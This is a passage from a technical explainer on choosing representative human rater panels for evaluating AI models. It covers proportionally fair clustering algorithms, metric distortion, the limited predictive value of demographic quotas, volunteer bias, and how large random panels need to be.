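If X has the seat, replacing X with Z would halve the distance to the representative for both Q and R. Replacing Z with Y would do the same for P and Q, and replacing Y with X would do the same for P and R. Now add an identical group of people and representatives far away, and let the six people fill three seats. Any two people are entitled to a seat, but one of the groups gets at most one representative, so two people in that group can always object.

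Researchers therefore use the α-core, in which a group may object only if each member would get more than α times closer. In the example, no panel is in the α-core for any α below 2.

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019), which introduced this condition for distances, also gives a simple algorithm called Greedy Capture:

1. Grow a ball around every possible representative, all at the same speed.
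2. When a ball contains n/k people (rounded up) who are not yet assigned, put its centre on the panel and assign those people to it.
3. Keep growing all the balls. If a panel member's ball reaches more unassigned people, assign them to that member too.
4. Stop when everyone has a representative.

Its panel is always in the α-core for α = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Suppose that a group large enough for one seat would prefer y, and let r be the distance from y to the group's furthest member, j. A ball of radius r around y would have contained the whole group, so some member i must already have been assigned to a panel member x at most r away. Let t be r divided by the distance from i to y. Switching to y brings i at most t times closer. The path from j to x through y and i is at most 2r plus the distance from i to y, so switching brings j at most 2 + 1/t times closer. The smaller of t and 2 + 1/t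 is never more than 1 + √2, so i and j cannot both gain by more than that factor.

### How close to the core a panel can come

For seven years, nobody knew whether some other method could guarantee a factor of 2 for every set of distances. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) showed that none can. They used a computer to find a case in which no panel achieves a factor below 2.1508. They searched for arrangements like the one with X, Y and Z, in which a majority wants to replace the single representative, whoever that is. Placing copies of such an arrangement far apart turns it into a problem with several seats.

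Their case depends on choosing representatives from a separate list, whereas a developer chooses raters from the people themselves. For this setting, Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) prove in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that a panel in the 2-core always exists. Earlier examples had ruled out any factor below 2. The proof first allows fractions of seats, for which a 1967 theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf guarantees a version of the exact core. It then rounds to whole people, which at most doubles the distances. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol produced the proof after first solving the case of one seat, and the three researchers checked and rewrote it. Nobody yet has a fast algorithm for finding such a panel, so in practice developers still have to rely on Greedy Capture's guarantee of 2.41.

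| Distances and candidates | Factor that some panel always achieves | Factor below which some cases have no panel |
|---|---|---|
| Any distances, separate list of candidates | 2.41 | 2.15 |
| Any distances, representatives chosen among the people | 2 | 2 |
| Straight-line distances | 2 | 1.15 |
| Only each person's ranking of candidates is known | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The last row comes from *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* (Kellerhals and Peters, 2025). It concerns what a method can guarantee without knowing the distances themselves, which matters when people can say which of two candidates is more like them but not by how much. Kellerhals and Peters also note that Greedy Capture does no better than 2.41 when distances are sums of differences along several dimensions. Weighted sums over attributes are distances of this kind, so a developer who uses them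 can't count on the better figure for straight-line distances.

The problem is easy with a single numerical attribute. If a developer lines up 1,000 people by age and takes every 50th, the panel of 20 is in the exact core. Only people strictly between two neighbouring panel members could all prefer someone else in that gap, and there are 49 of them, one fewer than the 50 people each seat represents.

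A panel can also come close to the smallest total distance and still be outside the core. If 49 people share one position and 51 share another, a single representative from the 49 gives a total distance only 4 per cent above the minimum, but the 51 could reduce their distance to zero by choosing one of their own. Conversely, Kellerhals and Peters prove that if no majority can get more than α times closer to another representative, the total distance is at most 2α + 1 times the minimum.

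### Requiring more than one similar person

This version of the core doesn't help the group of 90. Everyone in it already has a representative at distance 1 or less, so no 34 of them could all get closer to someone else. Greedy Capture helps them even less. It assigns all 90 to the first panel member, whose ball eventually reaches the other ten people, so the algorithm stops with one seat filled and doesn't specify who fills the other two.

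Ebadian and Micha therefore measure a person's distance to the q-th closest panel member, which they call the q-cost. If q is 1, people care only about their closest representative. If q is 2, they want two members who are similar to them. A panel P is in the α-q-core if there is no alternative panel P′ for which

number of people whose q-cost under P is more than α times their q-cost under P′ ≥ size of P′ × n/k.

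With q = 2, the panel with one member from each group fails badly. Everyone in the large group is at distance 100 from their second-closest representative. A group needs 67 people to claim two seats, and this one has 90, so it can choose two of its own members and reduce this distance to 1. Any panel in the 2-core must give the large group at least two seats, even with α as high as 99.

The right q depends on the number of seats. With six seats, a panel with two members from each group satisfies the condition for q = 2 but fails it for q = 3, 4 and 5, although the 90 people are entitled to five seats. Minimising the total distance to the second-closest member also gives each group two seats. An algorithm that works for every q at once avoids these problems, and the developer doesn't have to choose q.

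A panel in the core may still leave out both small groups, because five people out of 100 are too few to be entitled to one of three seats. A developer who wants those groups on the panel needs a coverage requirement.

### Equal chances and a guarantee for every draw

A simple random draw gives everyone the same chance of selection, k/n, and comes close to satisfying the core on average. For every q and any alternative panel, the expected number of people who would be more than four times closer to that panel than to the random one is smaller than the number needed to claim its seats. But a single draw can violate the core by any factor unless q equals k. In the example with three seats, a random panel has fewer than two members from the large group about 2.6 per cent of the time.

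Ebadian and Micha designed FairGreedyCapture to keep the equal chances and avoid such draws:

1. Give each person a share of k/n, which is their chance of selection.
2. Grow a ball around every person, all at the same speed.
3. When the unused shares in a ball add up to at least 1, form a group from exactly 1 of them. A person's share may be split between groups.
4. Repeat until all the shares are used, which produces k groups.
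5. Draw one person from each group, with probabilities equal to the shares in it.

The draws in the last step have to be coordinated, because otherwise someone whose share is split between groups could be drawn twice. The algorithm writes the shares as a table with a row for each group and a column for each person, then adds rows until the table is square and every row and column adds up to 1. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved that any such table is a weighted average of tables containing only zeros and ones, with a single one in each row and column. Each of these tables gives a valid panel, and the algorithm picks one with probability equal to its weight.

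In the example, everyone has a share of 0.03, so the large group has 2.7 in total. At radius 1, the algorithm forms two groups entirely from the large group's members. The last group contains the remaining 0.7 from the large group and 0.15 from each small group. Every panel therefore has at least two members from the large group, and the third seat goes to one of the ten people outside it 30 per cent of the time.

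Every panel the algorithm can draw is in the 6-q-core for every q. The proof resembles the one for Greedy Capture. If a coalition wants another panel, at least qn/k of its members lie within 2c of one member, where c is that member's q-cost under the alternative. Their shares add up to at least q, so they belong to at least q groups that formed at a radius of 2c or less. Each of these groups has a representative on the panel, who is at most 4c from the coalition member in the same group and therefore at most 6c from that one member. That member's q-th closest representative is then at most six times as far away as under the alternative.

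No lottery with equal chances can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose one person is at distance 1 from everyone else, and the others are at distance 2 from each other. When a panel leaves out the central person, as most panels do under equal chances, most people are twice as close to that person as to anyone on the panel. According to the full version of the paper, the exact factor for FairGreedyCapture when q = 1 is (3 + √17)/2, or about 3.56. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (2023) extends the analysis to groups that object because their total distance would fall, even if some members would end up further away.

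These results assume that the organiser can draw from the whole population. If only volunteers are available, Ebadian and Micha suggest treating membership of each ball as an additional attribute with a minimum of one seat. The organiser can then use LEXIMIN to draw a panel that meets both these minimums and the ordinary quotas. This brings back the problems of quotas, because a ball may contain no volunteers, or no panel may satisfy all the limits.

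### How much difference it makes on real populations

Ebadian and Micha also show how to check a panel selected by any method. For q = 1, their check considers each person as an alternative representative and calculates how many times closer everyone else would be to that person than to their nearest panel member. If at least n/k people would be more than α times closer to the same person, the panel is not in the α-core. For larger q, the check tests each person together with their q − 1 closest neighbours. This gives an estimate α̂ of the violation, and the true violation is at most 3α̂ + 2.

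They compared FairGreedyCapture with random selection for panels of 40, using five attributes from the Adult census data. Random panels often left out groups of people who had identical profiles and were entitled to a seat. Such a group could reduce its distance to zero, so the violation was infinite. This happened in 84 per cent of random panels with q = 1, 9 per cent with q = 2 and 36 per cent with q = 3. The figure for q = 1 is probably high because many groups were entitled to a seat. Any profile shared by at least 2.5 per cent of people is entitled to one of the 40 seats, and a random panel will miss a profile shared by 3 per cent about 30 per cent of the time. One profile was shared by about 8.3 per cent of the population, enough for three seats. With FairGreedyCapture, the measured violation averaged less than 1.6 for every q.

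The difference was much smaller for 2,204 British respondents to the European Social Survey, described by about 250 attributes. FairGreedyCapture's average violation was below 1.25, and random panels were only slightly worse for small q. No profile had more than 0.2 per cent of the population, so no group could gain much by choosing its own members. FairGreedyCapture thus helps most when people form tight clusters. Adding many attributes can make these clusters disappear from the data, even if people's opinions are clustered.

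### Whether the panel decides as the population would

We can also judge a panel by its decisions. Suppose the panel with one member from each group chooses between two rules for a model. Rule A is at distance 1 from everyone in the large group and 100 from everyone else. Rule B is a compromise between the small groups, at distance 50 from their members and 95 from the large group. The panel's total distance is 201 for A and 195 for B, so it chooses B. But across all 100 people, the total is 1,090 for A and 9,050 for B, about 8.3 times as much. A panel with two members from the large group would have chosen A.

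This ratio is called metric distortion. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters) calculates how large it can get if people and options lie in the same space and the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its members. For any way of choosing a small panel without a lottery, the ratio can come close to 5. Suppose everyone is at distance 2 from everyone else. One option is at distance 3 from the panel members and 1 from all the others, while a second is slightly less than 3 from the panel members and almost 5 from the others. The panel will choose the second option, even though it is almost five times as far from everyone outside the panel.

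With any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of selection, the average distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n. Equal chances alone can't guarantee much better than this. If half the people hold one position and half another, such a lottery could seat all of one half or all of the other, and its average distortion can come close to 2.

Random selection does better if the panel is large enough. To keep the average distortion below 1 + ε with m options, the panel needs a number of members proportional to ln(m/ε)/ε², regardless of the population's size. The constants in the proof are large. With ten options, about 400 members are enough for an average distortion of 1.5, and about 12,000 for 1.1. The number of options matters much less, and a thousand options would raise the 400 to only about 630. Caragiannis and colleagues also show that, apart from the constants, no selection method can generally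 work with a much smaller panel.

An unlucky random panel can still decide very badly. If 20 of 1,000 people want one option and the rest want another, a panel of just those 20 makes a choice 49 times as bad as the best one. FairGreedyCapture limits the distortion of every panel it draws to 127 if the panel has at least three members. That limit is too high to be reassuring, but it doesn't grow with the population as the limit for random selection does. In tests on the Adult data and on Austrian survey data, FairGreedyCapture had a lower average distortion than random selection, and both averages approached 1 as panels grew.

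In these tests the options were the positions of other people in the dataset, so nobody expressed an opinion. The theory likewise assumes that people who are close in the measured space want similar decisions. It also assumes that the panel knows how strongly its members feel. If members only rank the options, the guarantee for a panel of this size weakens from 1 + ε to about 3 with one voting rule, and to somewhat below 3 with a more recent, randomised one.

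### Choosing model agents to represent people

Nguyen and colleagues use the facility-location score to choose language-model agents instead of human raters. Each agent is a model prompted with a few questions and the answers real people gave.

Even the greedy algorithm cannot search every possible agent. With 500 survey respondents and 40 questions, there are 20,000 answers and about 1.3 trillion ways to put three of them into a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore build one agent from each person's own answers, then choose greedily among these 500. The guarantee becomes 63 per cent of γ × best score − ρ, where γ measures how much is lost by considering only agents based on real individuals, and ρ is how far an agent can be from the person it imitates. Another of their methods builds each prompt one answer at a time, but it has no guarantee.

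They tested the methods on 50 maths students, 500 American survey respondents and 100 annotators of paintings, who were simulated by language models. In all three groups, agents chosen by the new methods were closer to the people, real or simulated, than randomly chosen agents were. The improvement was modest for the students. With ten agents and six different underlying models, the nearest agent differed from a student on an average of 30 to 38 per cent of the new questions, compared with 35 to 46 per cent for random agents.

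The method selects models rather than people. It first needs answers from the people it is meant to represent, and its agents' answers to new questions are predictions that a developer would have to check against human judgments. It also has the same bias as the k-median panel. In the example with 100 people, two of the three agents would represent ten of them, so a developer who wanted to know the majority view would have to weight each agent's answers by the number of people closest to it.

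## How well recorded attributes stand in for judgments

All the methods described so far choose people by recorded attributes, which often predict judgments only weakly. A short calculation shows how much more accurate a panel becomes when a developer balances it on such an attribute.

### How much balancing a panel gains

Suppose a panel rates one answer from a model, and the developer averages the ratings. If ratings of that answer have variance σ² across the population, the average rating from k people drawn at random has variance σ²/k.

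The variance σ² has two parts. One comes from differences between the averages of groups, such as women and men, and the other from differences between people within each group. R² is the first part's share of the total:

R² = variance between group averages / σ².

A random panel can be unlucky in two ways. It can have too many women, and the women on it can be unusual. Giving each group exactly its share of the seats prevents the first kind of bad luck but not the second, so it lowers the variance of the panel's average from σ²/k to about

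σ²(1 − R²)/k.

A random panel would need k/(1 − R²) members to be equally accurate.

| R² | Random raters needed to match 100 balanced raters | Standard error of a 50 per cent result with 100 balanced raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 0.05 | 105 | 4.9 points |
| 0.10 | 111 | 4.7 points |
| 0.30 | 143 | 4.2 points |
| 0.50 | 200 | 3.5 points |

R² can be small even when groups clearly differ. Suppose 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men find an answer offensive, and half the population are women. Each group's average is then ten points from the overall 50 per cent, so the variance between groups is 0.01 out of a total of 0.25. R² is only 0.04, and 100 raters split evenly between women and men estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 104 raters chosen at random.

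Real values are similarly low. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much demographic attributes explain disagreement about whether a text is offensive. No single attribute explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in the D3CODE dataset, 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN or 1.7 per cent in DICES. At best, balancing 100 raters on one attribute did as much as adding two to seven raters. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, gender, income and political leaning also explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

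Several attributes together can explain more than one alone. If seven unrelated attributes each explained 3 per cent of the variance in judgments and their effects added up, R² would be 0.21, and 100 balanced raters would be worth 127 chosen at random. But real attributes overlap. For example, age may already explain part of what education explains.

### The error that quotas leave in place

The formula assumes that the people who join the panel from each group are typical of that group. If they are not, quotas leave an error that does not shrink as the panel grows.

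Suppose half the people in every demographic group hold a certain view, and those who hold it volunteer twice as often as those who don't. Out of 100 people in a group, perhaps four of the 50 who hold the view volunteer and two of the other 50. Two thirds of the volunteers then hold the view. Since this is true in every group, a panel that meets every demographic quota will still, on average, have two thirds of its members holding a view that half the population holds. In general, if a share p of a group holds the view and these people volunteer r times as often as the rest, their share of the group's volunteers is

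rp / (rp + 1 − p).

The resulting error is 17 percentage points, compared with a standard error of about 5 points for a random sample of 100.

Demographic quotas barely help even if the view is more common in some groups. If 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men hold it, then by the formula, 75 per cent of female volunteers and 57 per cent of male volunteers will hold it. On a panel with equal numbers of women and men, 66.1 per cent would hold the view, compared with 66.7 per cent without the quota.

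A quota removes the whole error only if volunteers with a given attribute judge like everyone else with that attribute. Suppose older people dislike a model's tone and seldom volunteer. An age quota solves the problem if the older people who volunteer are typical of their age, but not if they are mostly technology enthusiasts.

### Which attributes people want represented

One response is to look for attributes that are closer to people's views. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. Respondents described themselves, then saw pairs of invented candidates for a citizens' assembly and picked the one who would better represent them "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns".

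This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of each option to measure how much each feature affects people's choices. On almost every attribute, each candidate had a 50 per cent chance of matching the respondent. The mismatch penalty for an attribute is how much less often respondents chose candidates who differed from them on that attribute than candidates who matched.

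In the first survey, 1,151 respondents made five choices for a general-purpose assembly, with each candidate's party shown, and five for an assembly on climate change, with climate concern shown instead. In the second, a separate sample of 576 people made ten choices for a climate assembly, with both shown. All the profiles also included seven demographic attributes. Kalayci and colleagues give each attribute's share of the total mismatch penalty:

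| Attribute | General assembly | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 36.3% | not shown | 27.8% |
| Climate concern | not shown | 38.0% | 21.8% |
| Age group | 14.1% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| Region | 14.1% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Education | 11.1% | 9.0% | 10.6% |
| Gender | 9.2% | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Ethnicity | 8.1% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Type of area | 4.7% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
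| Disability | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

For the general assembly, the published figures imply penalties of about 34 percentage points for a different party and 13 for a different age group. When both party and concern were shown, the penalties were about 20 points for party and 16 for concern. The seven demographic attributes together still made up at least half of the total penalty in every task.

The importance of an attribute also seemed to depend on who was choosing. For the general assembly, the age penalty was 21 points among respondents aged 16 to 29 and 10 to 12 points in the older groups. The gender penalty was 12 points for women and 5 for men. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not formally test the differences between groups.

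The same choices offer a way to estimate the weights in a measure of distance between people, which methods such as FairGreedyCapture take as given. Kalayci and colleagues fitted one weight per attribute so that, as often as possible, the chosen candidate was closer to the respondent than the rejected one. They used 85 per cent of respondents for fitting and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 20 different splits. The table shows how often each rule predicted the choices of people it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time:

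| Rule | General assembly | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| More matching attributes | 66.6% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| Learned distance | 72.5% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Weights that vary with the respondent | 73.8% | 77.7% | 71.0% |

A single distance for everyone therefore works fairly well, and much more complicated models add little. But it must have unequal weights and include more than demographics. With only the seven demographic attributes, the learned distance was right 60.2 per cent of the time in the last task.

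Distance also cannot capture an asymmetry in these choices, because it is the same in both directions. People who were very concerned about the climate strongly preferred a candidate who shared their level of concern to a less concerned one, but people who were fairly concerned had no comparable preference for a candidate at their own level over a more concerned one.

The study measures whom people feel represented by, but those people might not judge a model's answers as they would. Its respondents also assessed individuals, whereas a panel represents people as a group. One respondent made this distinction, writing that ethnicity, gender and disability should count only to ensure that those groups are present.

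### Whether other quotas protect an omitted attribute

Kalayci and colleagues then tested what happens when an organiser leaves out an attribute that people care about. They treated the 1,151 respondents to the first survey as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four rules. For the panels with quotas, they used LEXIMIN for the lottery and let each group's number of seats differ by up to one from its proportional share of the pool.

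Each panel's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its shares of people at the four levels of climate concern and the pool's shares. This equals the fraction of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool.

| Selection rule | Mean error on climate concern | Equivalent seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no quotas | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
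| Quotas on seven demographic attributes | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| The same quotas, plus party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| The same quotas, plus party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

The first three averages are so close that chance in drawing the panels could explain the differences. A quota on concern itself reduced the error by 62 per cent compared with random selection. In further tests with panels of 20 to 80 people and tighter or looser quotas, quotas on concern always reduced the error, while demographic and party quotas sometimes reduced it and sometimes increased it.

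Party was only a limited substitute for climate concern. In the pool, 69 per cent of Green supporters were very concerned, against 15 per cent of Reform UK supporters, but the overall association was moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square of V, about 0.07, is the average R² here. By the variance formula, balancing party should therefore lower the typical error by only about 3.5 per cent, from 0.0939 to 0.0906, which is close to the 0.0910 in the experiment.

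The experiment compared panels with the pool rather than the UK public, so it measured only the error due to chance. If people who worry about the climate are more likely to answer surveys about it, the pool would have too many of them, and so would all four kinds of panel. Even panels chosen with the quota on concern would have too many, because the quota's targets came from the pool.

### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

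Inferring individuals' behaviour from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy, after work by Robinson in 1950. In the example where 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men find an answer offensive, someone who guesses "offensive" for every woman and "not offensive" for every man is right only 60 per cent of the time. Two people agree 52 per cent of the time if they are the same gender and 48 per cent if they are not.

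Actual raters show similarly small gaps. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of raters from the same demographic group with pairs from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 per cent, and the two kinds of pair differed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct test of whether demographics help predict individual raters' judgments. It used 111,780 judgments of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 raters in the United States. The basic model had a separate output layer for each rater. The researchers then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built versions in which they shuffled people between groups at random.

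The demographic layers produced no statistically significant improvement over either the basic model or the shuffled groups. For women, for instance, the average score was 62.23 out of 100 without group layers, 62.25 with gender layers and 62.41 with shuffled groups. The models had also learned from each rater's other judgments, so the experiment shows that demographics add little to a record of those judgments. A developer choosing among new applicants usually has no such record, and demographics may be more useful in that case. The comments covered toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographics to help more with content about the groups in question.

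Group averages are much easier to predict than individual judgments because individual quirks cancel out, while any difference between the groups stays the same size. With 100 women and 100 men, the 20-point gap in the example is almost three times its standard error of 7 points, although gender still predicts any one person's judgment poorly.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they asked language models to predict people's judgments. Telling the models about raters' demographics and prompting them to reason about these raised balanced accuracy for individuals only from 58.7 to 58.8 per cent, but reduced the mean squared error for the average of all raters from 0.191 to 0.128.

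### Where demographic differences still matter

When R² is small, demographic quotas do little to make an overall average more accurate, but groups may still reach different decisions about some models or answers.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, for which 23,404 people in the United States and the UK compared 28 models in conversations on topics of their choice. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

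These shifts can look larger than the differences in opinion behind them, because when many models are nearly tied, a small change in preference can move a model several places. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a post about an earlier release with 27 models, concludes that the differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. The three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Their data still give developers reason to check results by age before choosing a model for older users.

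Demographics can also matter for particular kinds of content. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive English texts, using both the raters' characteristics and the wording of the texts. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. In one, hateful words influenced older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. In the other, older conservatives rated texts as less hateful than younger conservatives did, while the pattern was reversed among liberals.

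A third dataset suggested that women may give higher toxicity ratings to texts with slurs about prostitution. Maurer and colleagues therefore recommend having many women of different backgrounds judge slurs that target women, while less controversial texts may need no special panel. Their statistical method suppresses small and uncertain effects, so it may have missed some demographic differences.

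They also split the raters in that third dataset into two random halves with similar characteristics, and both groups judged the same texts. Only about half of the detected effects appeared in both groups. Two panels with similar recorded attributes can therefore still judge by somewhat different standards.

The DIVE dataset gives more detail on intersections. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. The raters judged the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The researchers had chosen images on which earlier raters disagreed.

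Differences between broad groups were statistically significant but small. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women gave higher ratings than men with a probability of 0.55, and Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters with a probability of 0.57. The probability was 0.503 between the youngest and oldest age groups, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. All three differences were smaller when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

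Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a figure above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. This ratio was 1.04 for all raters aged 18 to 27, about 1.4 for Black raters of that age, and about 1.3 for Black raters aged 28 to 43. Most other combinations of attributes were much closer to 1, so combining attributes reveals only a few distinctive groups.

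In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from outside it, and compared their average ratings. Of the 450 images chosen for bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6 per cent) that the other raters would have passed. A developer who looked only at overall averages would probably miss these images. However, each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so the repeated draws mostly reused the same people. A few unusual raters could account for some of these cases.

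R² is a poor measure for this purpose because a small group contributes little to the total variance. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, and 40 per cent of its members find an answer harmful, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Membership explains only 4 per cent of the variation, although members are four times as likely to object. A proportional panel of 100 would include five members of the group, of whom perhaps two would object. The overall result of 11 or 12 per cent would not show this difference. To detect the harm, the developer needs to recruit more people from the group and report their results separately.

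Legitimacy is another reason for demographic balance. Kalayci and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an assembly's members as "people like me" considered it more legitimate and were more willing to accept its conclusions. In other experiments, unbalanced panels could reduce legitimacy, though the effect varied between studies. A developer may therefore have good reason to balance a panel by gender and ethnicity even if this hardly changes the average rating.

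### Adding questions about attitudes

If demographics predict judgments weakly, a developer can ask applicants about their attitudes. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites research that gave more importance to attitudes directly related to the rating task than to demographics. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people judged which of 19 values a social media post expressed. For eight of these values, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

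Maurer and colleagues found strong effects for attitudes to individual texts, such as whether the rater thought a comment should be removed. But these attitudes are almost the judgments the developer wants to collect, and raters can't give them before seeing the comment, so questions for selecting raters have to be more general. In one dataset, the importance people attached to protecting others from harm had a clear effect in both halves of the panel.

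A good attitude question can improve the panel considerably. Suppose half the population answers yes to a question, and the view the developer wants to measure is held by 80 per cent of those who answer yes and 20 per cent of those who answer no. R² is then 0.36, so 100 raters balanced on the question give as precise an estimate as 156 unbalanced raters. But if people who hold the view still volunteer twice as often, whatever their answer, a quota on the answers only lowers the view's share of the panel from 66.7 to 61.1 per cent. The view's share of the population is 50 per cent, so the quota removes just a third of the error.

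The developer also needs to know how the population would answer. A census gives the number of people in each age group but not how many distrust technology. Surveys can provide estimates, but people who distrust technology may avoid surveys too. If they do, a quota based on the survey will reproduce its error in the panel.

Misreporting is a greater risk with attitudes than with age or region, because a developer can't verify that an applicant is a sceptic. Asking about many attitudes makes it harder for applicants to guess which ones affect selection, but it takes more of their time and collects answers the developer may never use. Political and religious views are sensitive, and a leak could harm the people who disclosed them. If the people a leak would harm most decline to answer or don't apply, asking the question makes the pool less representative.

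Quotas on opinions can also largely determine a panel's vote in advance, for example when the panel is to decide whether a model should discuss abortion and the organiser sets quotas on views about that question. This may be acceptable when the aim is to estimate current opinion and the targets are reliable, but it defeats the purpose of a panel whose members are supposed to deliberate and perhaps change their minds.

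A pilot study can show whether a question is worth asking. The developer has a few hundred people rate a varied sample of answers and complete a longer questionnaire, then calculates how much each question adds to R² for each topic. If a question raises R² from 0.05 to 0.15, it reduces chance error as much as adding 12 raters to a panel of 100. Hiring 12 more people may well be cheaper and less intrusive than asking everyone the question. But adding raters cannot correct for who volunteers, so a question that predicts both judgments and willingness to take part can be much more useful than its effect on R² alone would indicate.

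A developer can record an attribute without setting a quota on it. HUMAINE recruited similar numbers from each group and afterwards weighted the results to match census figures. Weighting leaves more valid panels to choose from than a quota does, and the developer can change the weights if better population figures appear. But weighting works badly when the panel has few or no people with the attribute, so the developer should still set a minimum number of seats for any group at particular risk of harm.

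## Groups that nobody has listed

Minimum seats, quotas and weights can only help groups the developer has thought to record. But people may share an experience that no questionnaire asks about, such as caring for a parent with dementia or losing savings to online fraud, and that experience may affect how they judge a model's answers. A simple random sample of the population gives such people seats roughly in proportion to their numbers, even if nobody has named the group or knows who belongs to it.

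### How large a random panel has to be

Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population, and the developer draws k people at random. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on the chance that the group's share of the panel differs from p by more than ε:

chance of a larger error ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

With G groups, the chance that at least one of them has a larger error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 2G × e^(−2kε²). To keep this sum at or below a failure chance δ, the developer needs

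k ≥ ln(2G/δ) / (2ε²).

For 1,000 groups, errors of up to ten percentage points and a failure chance of 5 per cent, this is ln(40,000)/0.02, or 530 people. The number of groups matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula:

| Groups | People needed for errors up to 10 points | People needed for errors up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 |
| 279,935 | 812 | 3,247 |
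| 1,000,000 | 876 | 3,501 |

With seven attributes of five values each, one can define 279,935 groups by fixing the values of one or more attributes. The groups may overlap, and their number doesn't depend on the size of the population.

*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* proves a similar result for characteristics that are a matter of degree, such as trust in technology on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares panel and population by the earth mover's distance, the average distance people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. This is stricter than comparing averages. If half the population is at 0 and half at 1, a panel whose members are all at 0.5 has the right average but is at distance 0.5 from the population. The required panel size again grows with the logarithm of the number of characteristics, but the constants in the proof are much larger.

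These guarantees apply when every possible panel, even a very lopsided one, is equally likely to be drawn. They don't necessarily hold for panels with quotas, even when a method like MAXENTROPY keeps the draw as random as the quotas allow. How large a panel needs to be under such lotteries is still an open problem.

### Small groups can still be absent

An error limit of ten points does nothing for a group with 2 per cent of the population, because a panel without any of its members is off by only two points. A more useful figure is the chance that the group has nobody on the panel, which for a large population is (1 − p)^k:

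| Random panel | Average number of members from a 2% group | Chance that a 5% group is absent | Chance that a 2% group is absent | Chance that a 1% group is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 13% | 45% | 67% |
| 145 | 2.9 | 0.06% | 5% | 23% |
| 530 | 10.6 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.5% |

If 1,000 groups each make up at least 2 per cent of the population, a random panel of 491 people has a 95 per cent chance of including someone from every group. But to get 30 members of a 2 per cent group, the developer would need a random panel of about 1,500.

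Reserving seats for a small group that the developer knows about is therefore much cheaper than enlarging the whole panel. A developer can also draw a random panel for the groups nobody has thought of, then recruit extra people from known small groups and give their ratings less weight in the overall average.

### Why the guarantee fails for volunteers

The formula compares the panel with the pool, so it guarantees nothing about the population when the pool consists of volunteers.

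Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, and its members volunteer at a fifth of everyone else's rate. They then make up 0.4 per cent of the pool. A random panel of 145 drawn from that pool will include none of them 55 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they volunteered at the same rate as everyone else. A larger panel will still, on average, give them only a fifth of their proportional share.

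Neither random invitations nor quotas reliably solve this, because people still choose whether to accept, and their willingness can differ within every recorded group.

### Infinitely many groups and issues

The formula doesn't work if there are infinitely many groups, because ln(2G/δ) is then infinite. This happens even with a single attribute like age, since "everyone over x" defines a different group for every x. In learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general conclusions from samples, the solution is to count the ways the groups can divide a sample instead of the groups themselves. If 100 people all have different ages, "everyone over x" can pick out only 101 sets of people, out of about 10³⁰ possible sets.

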